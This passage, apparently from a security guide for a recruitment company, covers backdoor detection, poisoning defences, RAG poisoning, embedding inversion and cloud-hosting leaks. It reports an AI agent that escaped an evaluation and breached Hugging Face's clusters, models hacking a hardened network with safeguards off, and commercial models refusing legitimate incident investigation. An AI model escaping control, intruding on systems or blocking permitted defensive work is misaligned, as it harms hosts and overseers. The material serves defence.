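A tester without access to the model's files or its base model can only try inputs and hope to hit the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answers back to it as new prompts. On the model where this worked best, it found a trigger in 7% of rounds. If the rounds were independent, a tester would need 42 of them for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Clean models gave a false alarm in only 0.17% of rounds, but over 42 rounds the chance of at least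 one false alarm would be 7%.

Results on small models do not carry over easily to large ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a backdoor research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. The paper concludes that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks later, suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic for fixed triggers.

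Reese and colleagues also found "natural" backdoors, which nobody planted. If nearly everyone in the training data who belonged to a certain rowing club got an interview, the club's name may work like a trigger. A scanner that flags the name has not found an attack, but the company still has to deal with the pattern, because Article 10(2) requires providers to examine their data for possible biases.

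### A defence with a proof

A company can also limit the harm from poisoned records without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote. A hash of each record determines which part it goes into, so adding new records cannot move existing ones. Each added record therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

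Suppose the company splits its 2 million applications into 50 parts of about 40,000, and the 50 models vote 34 to 16 to invite an applicant. An attacker needs to change nine votes to get a 25–25 tie. The number of added or removed records that the result is certain to survive is

(34 − 16 − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if ties go to "invite" and 1 if they go to "reject". This gives 9 or 8. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the old record from one part and may put the new one in another, so the result is certain to survive only four altered records in either case. The proof holds for any kind of poisoned record. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this includes backdoors, provided that the trigger does not work on a model trained without poison.

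Nine is far fewer than the 250 records in the earlier example. The winning side would need a lead of 500 votes to withstand 250 poisoned records. With the same 68% to 32% split, that would take about 1,390 parts, each with only about 1,440 applications. Models trained on so little data are worse and disagree more, which reduces the lead.

Levine and Feizi's tests show that splitting the training data can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, 50 parts gave 70.2% accuracy, and at least half of the test results could withstand nine changes to the training data. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the number of changes to five. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, 1,200 parts still gave 95.9% accuracy, and at least half of the results could withstand 448 changes.

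The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the company distrusts only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the records and take only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10, this gave 89.0% accuracy with 1,000 parts and withstood 392 flipped labels. This method would suit a company that trusts its applications but not its labelling firm, though it would not protect against a vendor who adds fake applications.

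Training 50 small models doesn't have to take much longer than training one large one, since each is trained on a fiftieth of the data. On CIFAR-10, it took about 75 minutes of GPU time in total. Scoring takes more computation, because every CV has to go through all 50 models. The vote also gives no protection if all 50 start from the same poisoned base model.

Later methods improve on these figures without removing the basic limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models in a way that strengthens the guarantee. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting with the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, offers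 a related guarantee.

### Retraining or forgetting

Once the company knows a model is poisoned, the surest repair is to retrain it on a copy of the data saved before the poison arrived. Removing only the poisoned records it has found is riskier. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data puts the backdoor into the new model as well. If the company finds 150 of 250 fakes and retrains on the remaining data, the 100 it missed may well be enough to recreate the backdoor. The company should leave out everything from the suspect supplier until it has checked the whole delivery.

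"Unlearning" methods are meant to remove the effect of certain records from an existing model without retraining it. Schoepf and Foster's method works when the owner has identified only some of the poisoned records, and it reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with an earlier method to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on the easier case where the owner has identified all the poisoned records, and the results still varied greatly with the type of attack. One method could no longer keep the model accurate when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Attackers can also design records that make unlearning slower, as *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows.

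Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because the owner cannot be certain that nothing remains. Retraining is therefore the better choice for the recruitment company. It only has to repeat the fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a language model from scratch. If the poison is in the base model, the company needs a different one, because repeating the fine-tuning would start from the same backdoor. In either case, it should add any trigger it has found to a few hundred ordinary CVs and confirm that the new model's scores do not change. This test would also provide useful evidence that the company has resolved the attack.

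### Who can run the checks?

| Check | What it requires | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and comparison with trusted data | Readable records and labels | The tenant, or a host that can read the data |
| Influence functions | Readable records and the model's files | The tenant on rented machines, often only the host on a managed platform |
| Probes, Microsoft's scanner and comparison of parameters | The model's files | The tenant if it can download the model, otherwise the host |
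| Comparison of outputs | Word probabilities from the fine-tuned model and its base | The tenant, if the interface supplies them |
| Partition and vote | Control over how training is split | The tenant, on a managed platform by ordering 50 separate training jobs |

If a tenant encrypts its data and keeps the key, the host cannot inspect the records, so the tenant has to do all the filtering itself. The tenant could still give the host the finished model to scan, although the model may reveal something about the applicants. A company without security staff may prefer a host that can read its data and offers to check it. The company then relies on the host's staff to look for poisoned records, including any that one of them has planted.

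A host that screens its customers' fine-tuning jobs may also be looking for customers who misuse a model, as Egler and colleagues' audit does, whereas the recruitment company is worried about being the victim. The host has a base-rate problem too. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious, an audit with Egler and colleagues' detection and false-alarm rates would catch about six and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. The company should therefore ask what a host screens for and what happens to a customer's job after a false alarm.

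## How can the data that a running system reads be protected?

A company can control who writes to a running system's data, hold new entries back for a while, and keep older versions to restore. It cannot check this data as thoroughly as a training set, because the data changes every day and affects the system's output as soon as it arrives.

The recruitment company can spend two weeks checking a vendor's 5,000 applications before training, then test the model before any employer uses it. But when an employer changes its hiring criteria, the new text enters the index at night and affects scores the next morning. Hashes are also less useful for the index. If the hash of the approved training set changes, something is wrong, but the index's hash changes every morning, so someone has to approve each change.

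Poisoned operational data are easier to remove than poisoned training data. Once the company deletes a false document, the system stops using it without any retraining. But the company still has to find and rescore every applicant whose score the document affected.

### False documents in the index

To build the index, a program splits each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of several hundred or more numbers). Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search also turns its query into a vector and returns the few passages whose vectors are closest to it. This way of supplying documents to a language model is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

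To steer the answer to a chosen question, an attacker has to plant a text that the search will find and that will mislead the language model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote each text in two parts, one for each purpose. In the simplest version, the first part is the question. They added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468, and the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attack did not require access to the collection's contents or to the language model.

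A large collection gives little protection because a planted text competes only with the few genuine passages on the same subject. If the system reads five passages and all five are false, the model receives nothing that contradicts them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one text per question.

These experiments used factual questions rather than CV scoring, and strangers cannot write to the company's index. But someone with an employer's stolen password could add a passage stating that warehouse jobs no longer require a forklift licence, or that holders of a certain private certificate should go straight to interview.

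Many published defences filter the passages before the language model reads them. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used planted texts containing the target question word for word, which makes the texts unusually easy to recognise. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts and changed nothing else, the search still found 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

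Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the setting that the filter would use. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, a filter that looks for contradictions between passages blocked 42% of genuine passages. If it blocked the passage on forklift licences, it would affect applicants in much the same way as an attack would.

A defence can also cause new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared a system's answers to 100 questions with and without each of several defences. With one planted passage per question and no defence, the model endorsed the attacker's answer 35 times. A defence called TrustRAG reduced this to 11, although on at least six questions the model endorsed the false answer only when the defence was on. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of false answers to 61. A separate detector, which measures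 how closely each passage matches the question, caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none that used five. The detector probably missed these because the five false passages resemble one another, so none stands out as a single false passage does among genuine ones.

Other defences examine the answer. *RAGuard* (2026) combines a search model trained to resist false passages with a check at the answering stage, but acknowledges that an attack designed to produce a stable wrong answer could evade this defence. Filters and answer checks are therefore useful as a second line of defence, after controls on who can write to the index.

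### The nightly update

Only the update program should be able to write to the index. Employers put their documents in a waiting area, where each can write only to its own folder. The update could then work like this:

1. Each evening, the employer's system sends a signed list of new, changed and deleted documents. The lists are numbered, so an attacker cannot send an old one again.
2. The update program checks the signature and the number, and sets aside any list that fails.
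3. A second person at the employer compares the old and new hiring criteria side by side and approves the change.
4. The program builds a new index beside the old one and scores the same 200 test CVs with both. They include several CVs for each job whose documents have changed.
5. If any score moves more than the approved changes can explain, the new documents wait until someone has found out why.
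6. Otherwise the new index goes into use the next day, and the company keeps the old one for 30 days.

The day's delay gives the employer time to notice a change it did not make, if the notice goes to someone other than the person who sent the change. But an employer that discovers an unlawful criterion should not have to wait, so two people acting together should be able to skip the delay. Deletions need the same checks as additions, because deleting the forklift requirement also changes scores.

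The test CVs will not reveal every attack. A false passage might affect only CVs that mention a certain rowing club, and the 200 test CVs might not include one. The second approval could still stop the passage, unless the attacker controls both accounts.

After release, the company can watch for sudden shifts. Suppose an employer normally invites 100 of its 500 weekly applicants. If each applicant has a 20% chance of being invited, the weekly total will usually be between about 82 and 118, so 140 invitations would need an explanation. This check would miss three extra invitations for an attacker's friends. It may also help to count how often the search returns each new passage. A passage that appears for half of all CVs on its first day, across unrelated jobs, is suspicious.

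If the company discovers on Friday that Tuesday's update contained a false document, it can switch back to Monday's index and reapply the later changes it still trusts. The log should show which applicants the system scored using the document.

Each employer should have its own index. In a shared index, the search has to filter passages by employer, and one programming error could show an employer's criteria to its competitors. Someone who stole one employer's password might also be able to plant a passage that affects applicants to all the other employers. The host should keep its tenants' indexes separate for the same reasons.

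Employees of the same company can also have different access rights. A recruiter for warehouse jobs may have no right to see the salary limits for managers, but the language model could reveal them in an answer. The system should therefore check the recruiter's current permissions during the search and remove forbidden passages before the model receives them. But if the company applied this check to scoring, the same CV could get different scores depending on who opened it. It would be fairer to score every CV for a job against the same approved criteria, and to check permissions when a recruiter asks a question.

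### Recovering text from vectors

Someone who copies only the vectors can recover part of the text. The attacker trains one model to guess a text from its vector and a second to improve the guess. The attacker computes a vector for each guess with the same embedding model and compares it with the stolen vector. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters. Training the two models took about 62 hours on five GPUs.

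The health prompts were not patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Longer passages are probably harder to recover word for word, but an attacker may need only a name. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that needs no new attack model for each embedding model. It reports a leakage rate above 80% on emails from the energy company Enron for every embedding model tested.

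Disguising the vectors is a weak defence. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to a standard length. Another adds random noise, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack designed for noisy vectors that needs no clean ones. The company should therefore protect vectors with the same encryption and access limits as the text, including limits on bulk downloads, because an ordinary user could extract vectors through the database's programming interface, as *ALGEN* (2025) notes.

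Deleting a vector may not remove it from the disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 vectors in ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500. Searches no longer returned the deleted vectors, but all 500 were still in the index file. In another test, the researchers used deleted vectors from 98 Wikipedia biographies to recover 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places, though little of the original wording.

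Encrypting the vectors and destroying the key reduced recovery to zero, and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. This works only if the key can't be recovered, and an ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on the disk. Destroying the key properly matters most if the company also indexes CVs, which applicants may ask it to erase. The old indexes the company keeps for rollback contain the same vectors, so they also need a fixed deletion date.

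### Example records in a model's context

Nassiri and colleagues attacked two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. Such a model reads a set of labelled rows, called its context, along with each new case. Their backdoor worked on any case with the trigger, but an attacker who wants to change only one prediction needs less.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested this on newer versions of the same models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, with 30 public data sets. The context held between 432 and 2,400 rows. For each case under attack, Alparslan replaced one to five rows with exact copies of the case that had the wrong label. In a control test, the copies had the correct label. The results include only cases that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

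| Forged rows | Wrong predictions, TabICL | Wrong predictions, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |

Correctly labelled copies changed almost no predictions, so the false label caused the errors. The models' performance on other cases hardly changed, so monitoring overall accuracy would not reveal the attack. The forged row also increased the influence of genuine rows with the same label. TabPFN gives each row a weight in a vote, and in successful attacks a single forged row got only 31% of the total weight on average. But the share held by genuine rows with the same label rose from 11% to 45%, and together these rows outweighed the rest.

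Models that learn by ordinary training can be just as vulnerable. One forged row changed 98.7% of the predictions of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but only 1.8% of those of a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The main difference is that an attacker has to add the forged row to an ordinary model's data before training. If a tabular foundation model reads a table that staff constantly update, the attacker can add the row just before the prediction and delete it just afterwards.

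Suppose an employer uses such a model for internal promotions, and the model's context is the personnel department's table of past candidates. A clerk who maintains the table and applies for promotion could add a copy of their own application marked "promoted". The employer could make this harder by giving the model an approved copy of the table that is updated once a month. If the model has to read the live table, few people should be able to write to it, and nobody should be able to enter outcomes while their own application is open.

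The system can also look for exact copies of each new case before it makes a prediction. In Alparslan's tests, this check found every forged row and gave a false alarm for about 2% of ordinary cases. It would miss a forged row that differs slightly from the case, and Alparslan did not test how well such rows work as an attack.

These example records do not fit neatly into the Act's definitions. Alparslan places them between training data and input data, and leaves the classification to lawyers. They resemble input data because they reach the model only when it makes a prediction and do not adjust its parameters, but they also resemble training data because the model infers its answer from them. CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard supports classifying them as input data, because it includes contextual information given to a running model in that category.

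If that reading is right, Article 10's quality criteria do not apply to the records that largely determine each prediction, and the employer is responsible under Article 26(4) for the relevance of the records it controls. Under either reading, the general duty of resilience in Article 15(5) should cover outside attacks on the records, as it should for the document index. A provider would be wise to apply Article 10's criteria anyway, because an authority might classify the records as training data.

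### Recruiters' corrections

If the company trains its next model on recruiters' corrections to scores, someone with a recruiter's account can slowly poison that model without access to any training files. About 35 poisoned examples might be enough, according to the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted, and one recruiter could enter that many in a week.

The company should store each correction with the account that made it, the date, the original score and the version of the model. Corrections should stay out of the approved training set until someone has reviewed them. If the company limits how many corrections each account can contribute, an attacker has to control more accounts. The company can also ask a second recruiter to assess some of the same CVs without seeing the first recruiter's decision.

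Honest corrections can cause harm too. Suppose the model gives applicants who trained abroad scores that are too low, and recruiters read only the top 50 CVs for each job. The recruiters will rarely see these applicants, let alone correct their scores. If the company treats uncorrected scores as right, the next model will learn the same error.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that Article 15(4) deals with such feedback loops. Providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" on the market must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It is unclear whether this covers a company that retrains once a year and releases the result as a new version. Such a company would still have to examine the corrections for bias under Article 10 once it trains with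 them.

A good way to break the loop is to have recruiters assess a random sample of all applicants without seeing their scores. If an employer has 10,000 applicants a month, a 2% sample is 200 CVs. If 2% of applicants trained abroad, the sample would include about four of them, so the employer would have to collect results over many months or sample this group more heavily.

### Logs

To explain a score later, the company has to know what the system read at the time. A log of only the CV and the score is not enough if someone has since changed the index or deleted a forged record. But copying more into the log gives the company more personal data to protect.

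The Act does not require full copies of what a recruitment system reads. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and these include the input data that led to a match. For each score, the recruitment company could record the application's number, the versions of the model and the index, the identifiers of the retrieved passages, and the recruiter's decision. It can then reconstruct what the system read, as long as it still has the CV and the passages as they were at the time.

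The company keeps old indexes for 30 days, which is too short for this. It should keep the text of replaced passages for at least as long as the log entries that refer to them. This is usually easy, because hiring criteria take up little space and contain little personal data.

Other laws, in particular on data protection, can override the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. A company that deletes everything after six months may be unable to answer an applicant who complains after eight. Keeping everything for years will be hard to justify under the GDPR, which limits how much personal data organisations keep and for how long. The company could keep full log entries while complaints are likely, and after that only the version numbers and overall statistics.

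Erasing one applicant's entries would also break the chain of hashes in an append-only log. Here too, the company can encrypt each applicant's details under a separate key and destroy that key instead of erasing the entries. The chain stays intact if the company computes the hashes from the encrypted entries. Once the key is destroyed, the entries no longer reveal whose application they concern, provided that their unencrypted parts do not contain the application number.

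## How do data leak from AI hosting, and which controls stop it?

Several of the best-known leaks from AI companies had ordinary causes, such as a storage link that gave access to far too much data or a database without a password. Managing accounts and networks carefully would have prevented them. Encryption limits what an intruder can read, unless the intruder can also get the keys.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

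In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face found an intruder in its internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious data set. Some data sets come with a small program that loads them, and others have a configuration file that the site's software interprets. The intruder used both routes to run its own code on a machine that processes data sets.

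From there it took control of the machine, collected credentials for other systems and moved through several internal clusters (groups of connected computers) over a weekend. It reached some internal data sets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or data sets. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content accessed was in five data sets containing solutions to hacking exercises.

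The intruder in the Hugging Face breach was an AI system working without human direction. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls the breach apparently one of the first of its kind. Elastic links it to an AI system's escape from an OpenAI evaluation that used ExploitGym, a set of exercises. That would explain why the system looked for solutions to the exercises.

Hugging Face has since closed both routes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened access to its clusters. The attack would have ended on the first machine if that machine had held no useful credentials and had not been connected to other internal systems. The recruitment company should open its vendors' deliveries on a machine isolated in this way. It should also accept only plain formats, such as tables of text, and refuse any data set that needs its own program to open it. Searching a file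 for poisoned records does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker's code can run as soon as the file is opened.

### Leaks that researchers found first

The security company Wiz found and reported the next three weaknesses. None has led to a confirmed theft, but outsiders cannot know whether someone else exploited them before Wiz reported them.

In 2023, Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a storage link to let others download some of their models. The link opened the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. It also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models other people were downloading. The link was valid until 2051. A read-only link to one folder, valid for a few weeks, would have prevented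 this. Keeping the public files in a separate account would have been safer still.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained over a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. Either a password or a private network address would have kept strangers out. The recruitment company's decision log is a similar target if it includes CVs, and companies often protect logs less carefully than training data.

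The third weakness was in software that many hosts use. A host often runs each customer's program in a container, which packages the program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from other programs. All containers on a machine share one operating system, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives them access to the GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take full control of the machine. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that an attacker needed only a three-line build file and a malicious software library.

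An attacker could have become a customer of a vulnerable host, uploaded such a container and gained access to everything other customers had on the same machine. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering as well as disclosure among the possible effects, so the flaw also threatened the integrity of training sets. As of July 2025, the US cyber defence agency CISA knew of no exploitation, according to its assessment in the official record of the flaw published by MITRE. Installing NVIDIA's fix removes the flaw. Even without the fix, an attacker inside a separate virtual machine would have taken over only that virtual machine.

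### Credentials and network paths

An account uses a credential, such as a password, secret key or storage link, to prove that it may have access. Programs often keep credentials in files, where an intruder can find them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

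A leaked credential is less useful if it expires quickly. When the training program starts, it can prove its identity to the host and receive a credential that lets it read only the approved data set and expires after an hour. Anyone who finds that credential in a log the next day cannot use it.

But an hour is long enough to steal the data. The company's 2 million applications take up about 20 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under three minutes. An intruder who controls the training machine can also keep requesting new credentials. The host should therefore accept the credential only from the company's own machines, and the company should restrict where those machines can send data.

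For the first part, the company can give its storage a private network path. The storage then has no public internet address, and only machines in the company's own section of the host's network can reach it. An outsider with a stolen password would first have to break into one of those machines.

A training machine needs to reach storage, the encryption key service and perhaps an internal store of approved software, so the company can block all other outgoing traffic. Blocking only known malicious addresses is a poor substitute, because the Hugging Face intruder ran its control system on ordinary public services that would not have been on such a list.

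Some outgoing traffic will remain, so the company should also monitor its volume. If the training machine normally sends out 50 megabytes of logs a day, a 20-gigabyte transfer is 400 times the usual amount. An attacker who only doubled the daily traffic might go unnoticed but would need 400 days to copy the whole 20-gigabyte set. At that rate, the attacker could copy the small bias-test set in a single day, which is another reason to store it elsewhere.

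### Keeping tenants apart

A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a container because it has its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among the virtual ones. If each tenant has its own virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach other tenants. Renting a whole physical machine removes the other tenants, but it costs more and does not protect data from the host's own staff.

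The recruitment company can choose between these when it rents machines. On a managed platform the host chooses, and it may run several customers' jobs in containers on one machine. The company should ask whether it gets its own virtual machine both during training and while the platform unpacks and converts its files, since Hugging Face's intruder got in during unpacking and conversion.

Tenants may also share a GPU, and Noor and colleagues cover two ways of dividing one. Multi-Instance GPU splits the hardware so that each user gets a fixed share of the memory and processing units. Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on the same GPU at once, which is fine when they all belong to one customer but isolates different customers only weakly.

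#### Clearing GPU memory

When a training job ends, the GPU's memory still contains parts of the model and the last batch of training data. The next customer's program may be able to read them unless the memory is cleared. The host should overwrite the memory or reset the GPU before assigning it to another tenant. Overwriting 80 gigabytes of GPU memory with zeros takes about 0.04 seconds at two terabytes per second.

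The host also has to clear the small working memories inside the processor. In January 2024, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits showed that, on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, a program could read data that another program had left in these memories. They used this data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find this leak on NVIDIA's GPUs.

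Clearing GPU memory does not remove data that have been moved elsewhere. Noor and colleagues describe serving systems that save GPU memory by moving the intermediate results of processed text to cheaper memory. For the recruitment company, those results come from CVs. The host has to clear them everywhere they are stored, including on local disks.

A tenant can have its own program overwrite the data at the end of each job. This helps if the host neglects to erase it, but the overwrite will not run if the job crashes first.

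### How envelope encryption works

Hosts usually protect stored data with envelope encryption, which uses two kinds of key. A data key encrypts the data and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a key service, usually in tamper-resistant hardware. To store a job application, the company's program takes these steps:

1. It asks the key service for a new data key. The service creates one at random and returns two copies, one readable and the other encrypted with the master key.
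2. The program encrypts the application with the readable data key. The NSA recommends AES-256, an encryption standard that it considers resistant to quantum computers.
3. It stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted application and erases the readable copy from memory.

To read the application later, the program sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks whether this account may use the master key, logs the request and returns the readable data key. The program decrypts the application and then erases the readable key.

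The company encrypts each of its 2 million applications with a separate 32-byte data key, so the data keys total about 64 megabytes. To replace the master key, it has to re-encrypt only those data keys, not the 20 gigabytes of applications. It has to re-encrypt everything if a thief has already copied readable data keys, or if someone breaks the algorithm that encrypts the applications.

Using a separate key for each application also makes theft easier to notice. A recruiter may open 50 applications a day, while a thief who wants them all needs 2 million data keys and leaves a log entry for each. With one data key for the whole set, a single request would unlock everything. If the key service allows an engineer's account 5,000 keys an hour, copying the whole set takes 400 hours, or more than 16 days. The training program needs all 2 million keys, so the company has to exempt the program's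 account from the limit and guard that account more closely.

### Who holds the master key?

In the simplest arrangement, the host creates the master key and uses it automatically. The tenant doesn't have to do anything, but the encryption protects the data only from someone who gets hold of a disk.

The tenant can instead manage a master key inside the host's key service. The tenant then decides which accounts may use the key, sees the log of requests and can disable the key as soon as it notices a theft. The added protection depends on the host's design. On some hosts, an account needs its own permission to use the key before it can read a file, so a thief with access only to the storage can't read the files. On others, the storage service has that permission and decrypts the file for anyone allowed to read it. In both designs the key is in the host's hardware, and an authority could order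 the host to use it. This is also true when the tenant creates the key elsewhere and uploads a copy, as some hosts allow.

A third option is to keep the master key outside the host, in the tenant's office or with another firm. The two versions of this give very different protection. In the first, the host's systems request a data key from the outside key service each time they need one. The tenant can refuse, so the host cannot read stored data on its own. But while the host is processing the data, both the data and the data key are readable in its machines' memory. In the second, the tenant encrypts the data before upload and decrypts them only on its own machines.

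| Who gets in? | Host holds the key | Tenant manages it at the host | Outside key, released to the host | Outside key, never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who steals a disk | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A thief with an account that can read storage | Not stopped | Stopped on some hosts | Stopped on some hosts | Stopped |
| Another tenant who takes over the machine doing the training | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
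| An insider at the host | Not stopped | Slowed down | Stopped from reading stored data, not data in use | Stopped |
| A government that orders the host to hand over data | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped from reading stored data, not data in use | Stopped |
| A thief or insider who controls the tenant's training program | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The host's GPUs cannot train on data encrypted with keys that never leave the tenant (the last column), unless the host has special hardware that keeps data secret during computation. Without such hardware, these keys are suitable for backups, old versions kept for an authority, and the bias-test set. For the bias-test set, they are also the safest way to meet Article 4a's ban on access by other parties. For the main training set, a key that the tenant manages at the host is a reasonable minimum. An outside key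 is worth the extra trouble if the tenant worries about foreign legal orders.

Using an outside key service makes operations considerably harder. If the service fails, training and scoring stop. If the company loses the master key, it loses all 2 million applications, so it needs a second copy of the key in another place and should practise using it.

### Deletion that the tenant can check

A company can delete one application by destroying its data key, or the whole set by destroying the master key, but only if no copy of the destroyed key survives. If last month's backup includes the encrypted data key and the master key still exists, the company can still read the "deleted" application, and so can anyone who breaks in. Hosts commonly delay destroying a master key for days or weeks in case the customer made a mistake, so the company has to allow for that delay when it schedules the deletion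 of its bias-test data.

To check that a key has been deleted, the company can try to decrypt a file and keep the log entry for the failed request. The failure is good evidence of deletion if the only copies of the key were in the company's own hardware. If the key was in the host's service, the failure shows only that the service no longer accepts the key, so the company needs the host's audit reports to check that every copy is gone.

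Destroying an encryption key does not remove unencrypted copies of the data. Training programs often unpack data onto the local disk of a rented machine, and engineers export samples to look at. To find such copies, the company can add a few invented applicants with unusual names to the data set, then search its disks, snapshots and logs for those names after the deletion. It should keep the invented records out of training. This search covers only the places the company can reach. For the host's drives, the company can ask for a record of the erasure method. The NSA refers to a NIST guideline, SP 800-88, for choosing a method.

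### How quickly can an AI system break in?

A host now has to expect AI attackers that work through the night and cost very little. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI reported that the best model had completed a much easier network in only three of ten attempts.

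The models started on a machine connected to the network, without accounts in its Windows domains, and had to obtain the password hash of the research domain's administrator. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

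Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that the public versions have. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responding to alarms. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest fixes. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. However, AISI notes that a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

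Zero Energy was also a small on-premises Windows network, quite unlike the systems of a large AI host. The Hugging Face intrusion is a closer comparison because an AI system got through several clusters of a real platform. OpenAI has stated that Astra was not involved in that intrusion, so the intrusion did not require the models that solved Zero Energy.

Safeguards on the leading models protect hosts for only a limited time. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking, and the gap had narrowed when it tested again in 2026. AISI did not know whether downloadable models would match the leading models' most recent gains as quickly. Britain's NCSC has already seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

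#### Detection

If an attack like the median GPT-6.2 Astra run started at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the attacker would have the administrator's password hash by about 9.30 on Saturday morning. A host whose staff read alarms on Monday would not discover the attack until two days later. After a similar weekend delay of its own, Hugging Face changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

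Some alarms need a faster response, so the host's software should act before a person does. If a training account suddenly requests keys from an unfamiliar machine, the software can suspend the account and then call someone. A false alarm interrupts the tenant's training job, but the tenant can resume it from a saved copy of the model.

The host also needs to work out quickly what the intruder accessed. Hugging Face used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. A host should have such a model installed and tested before an incident.

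#### Patching

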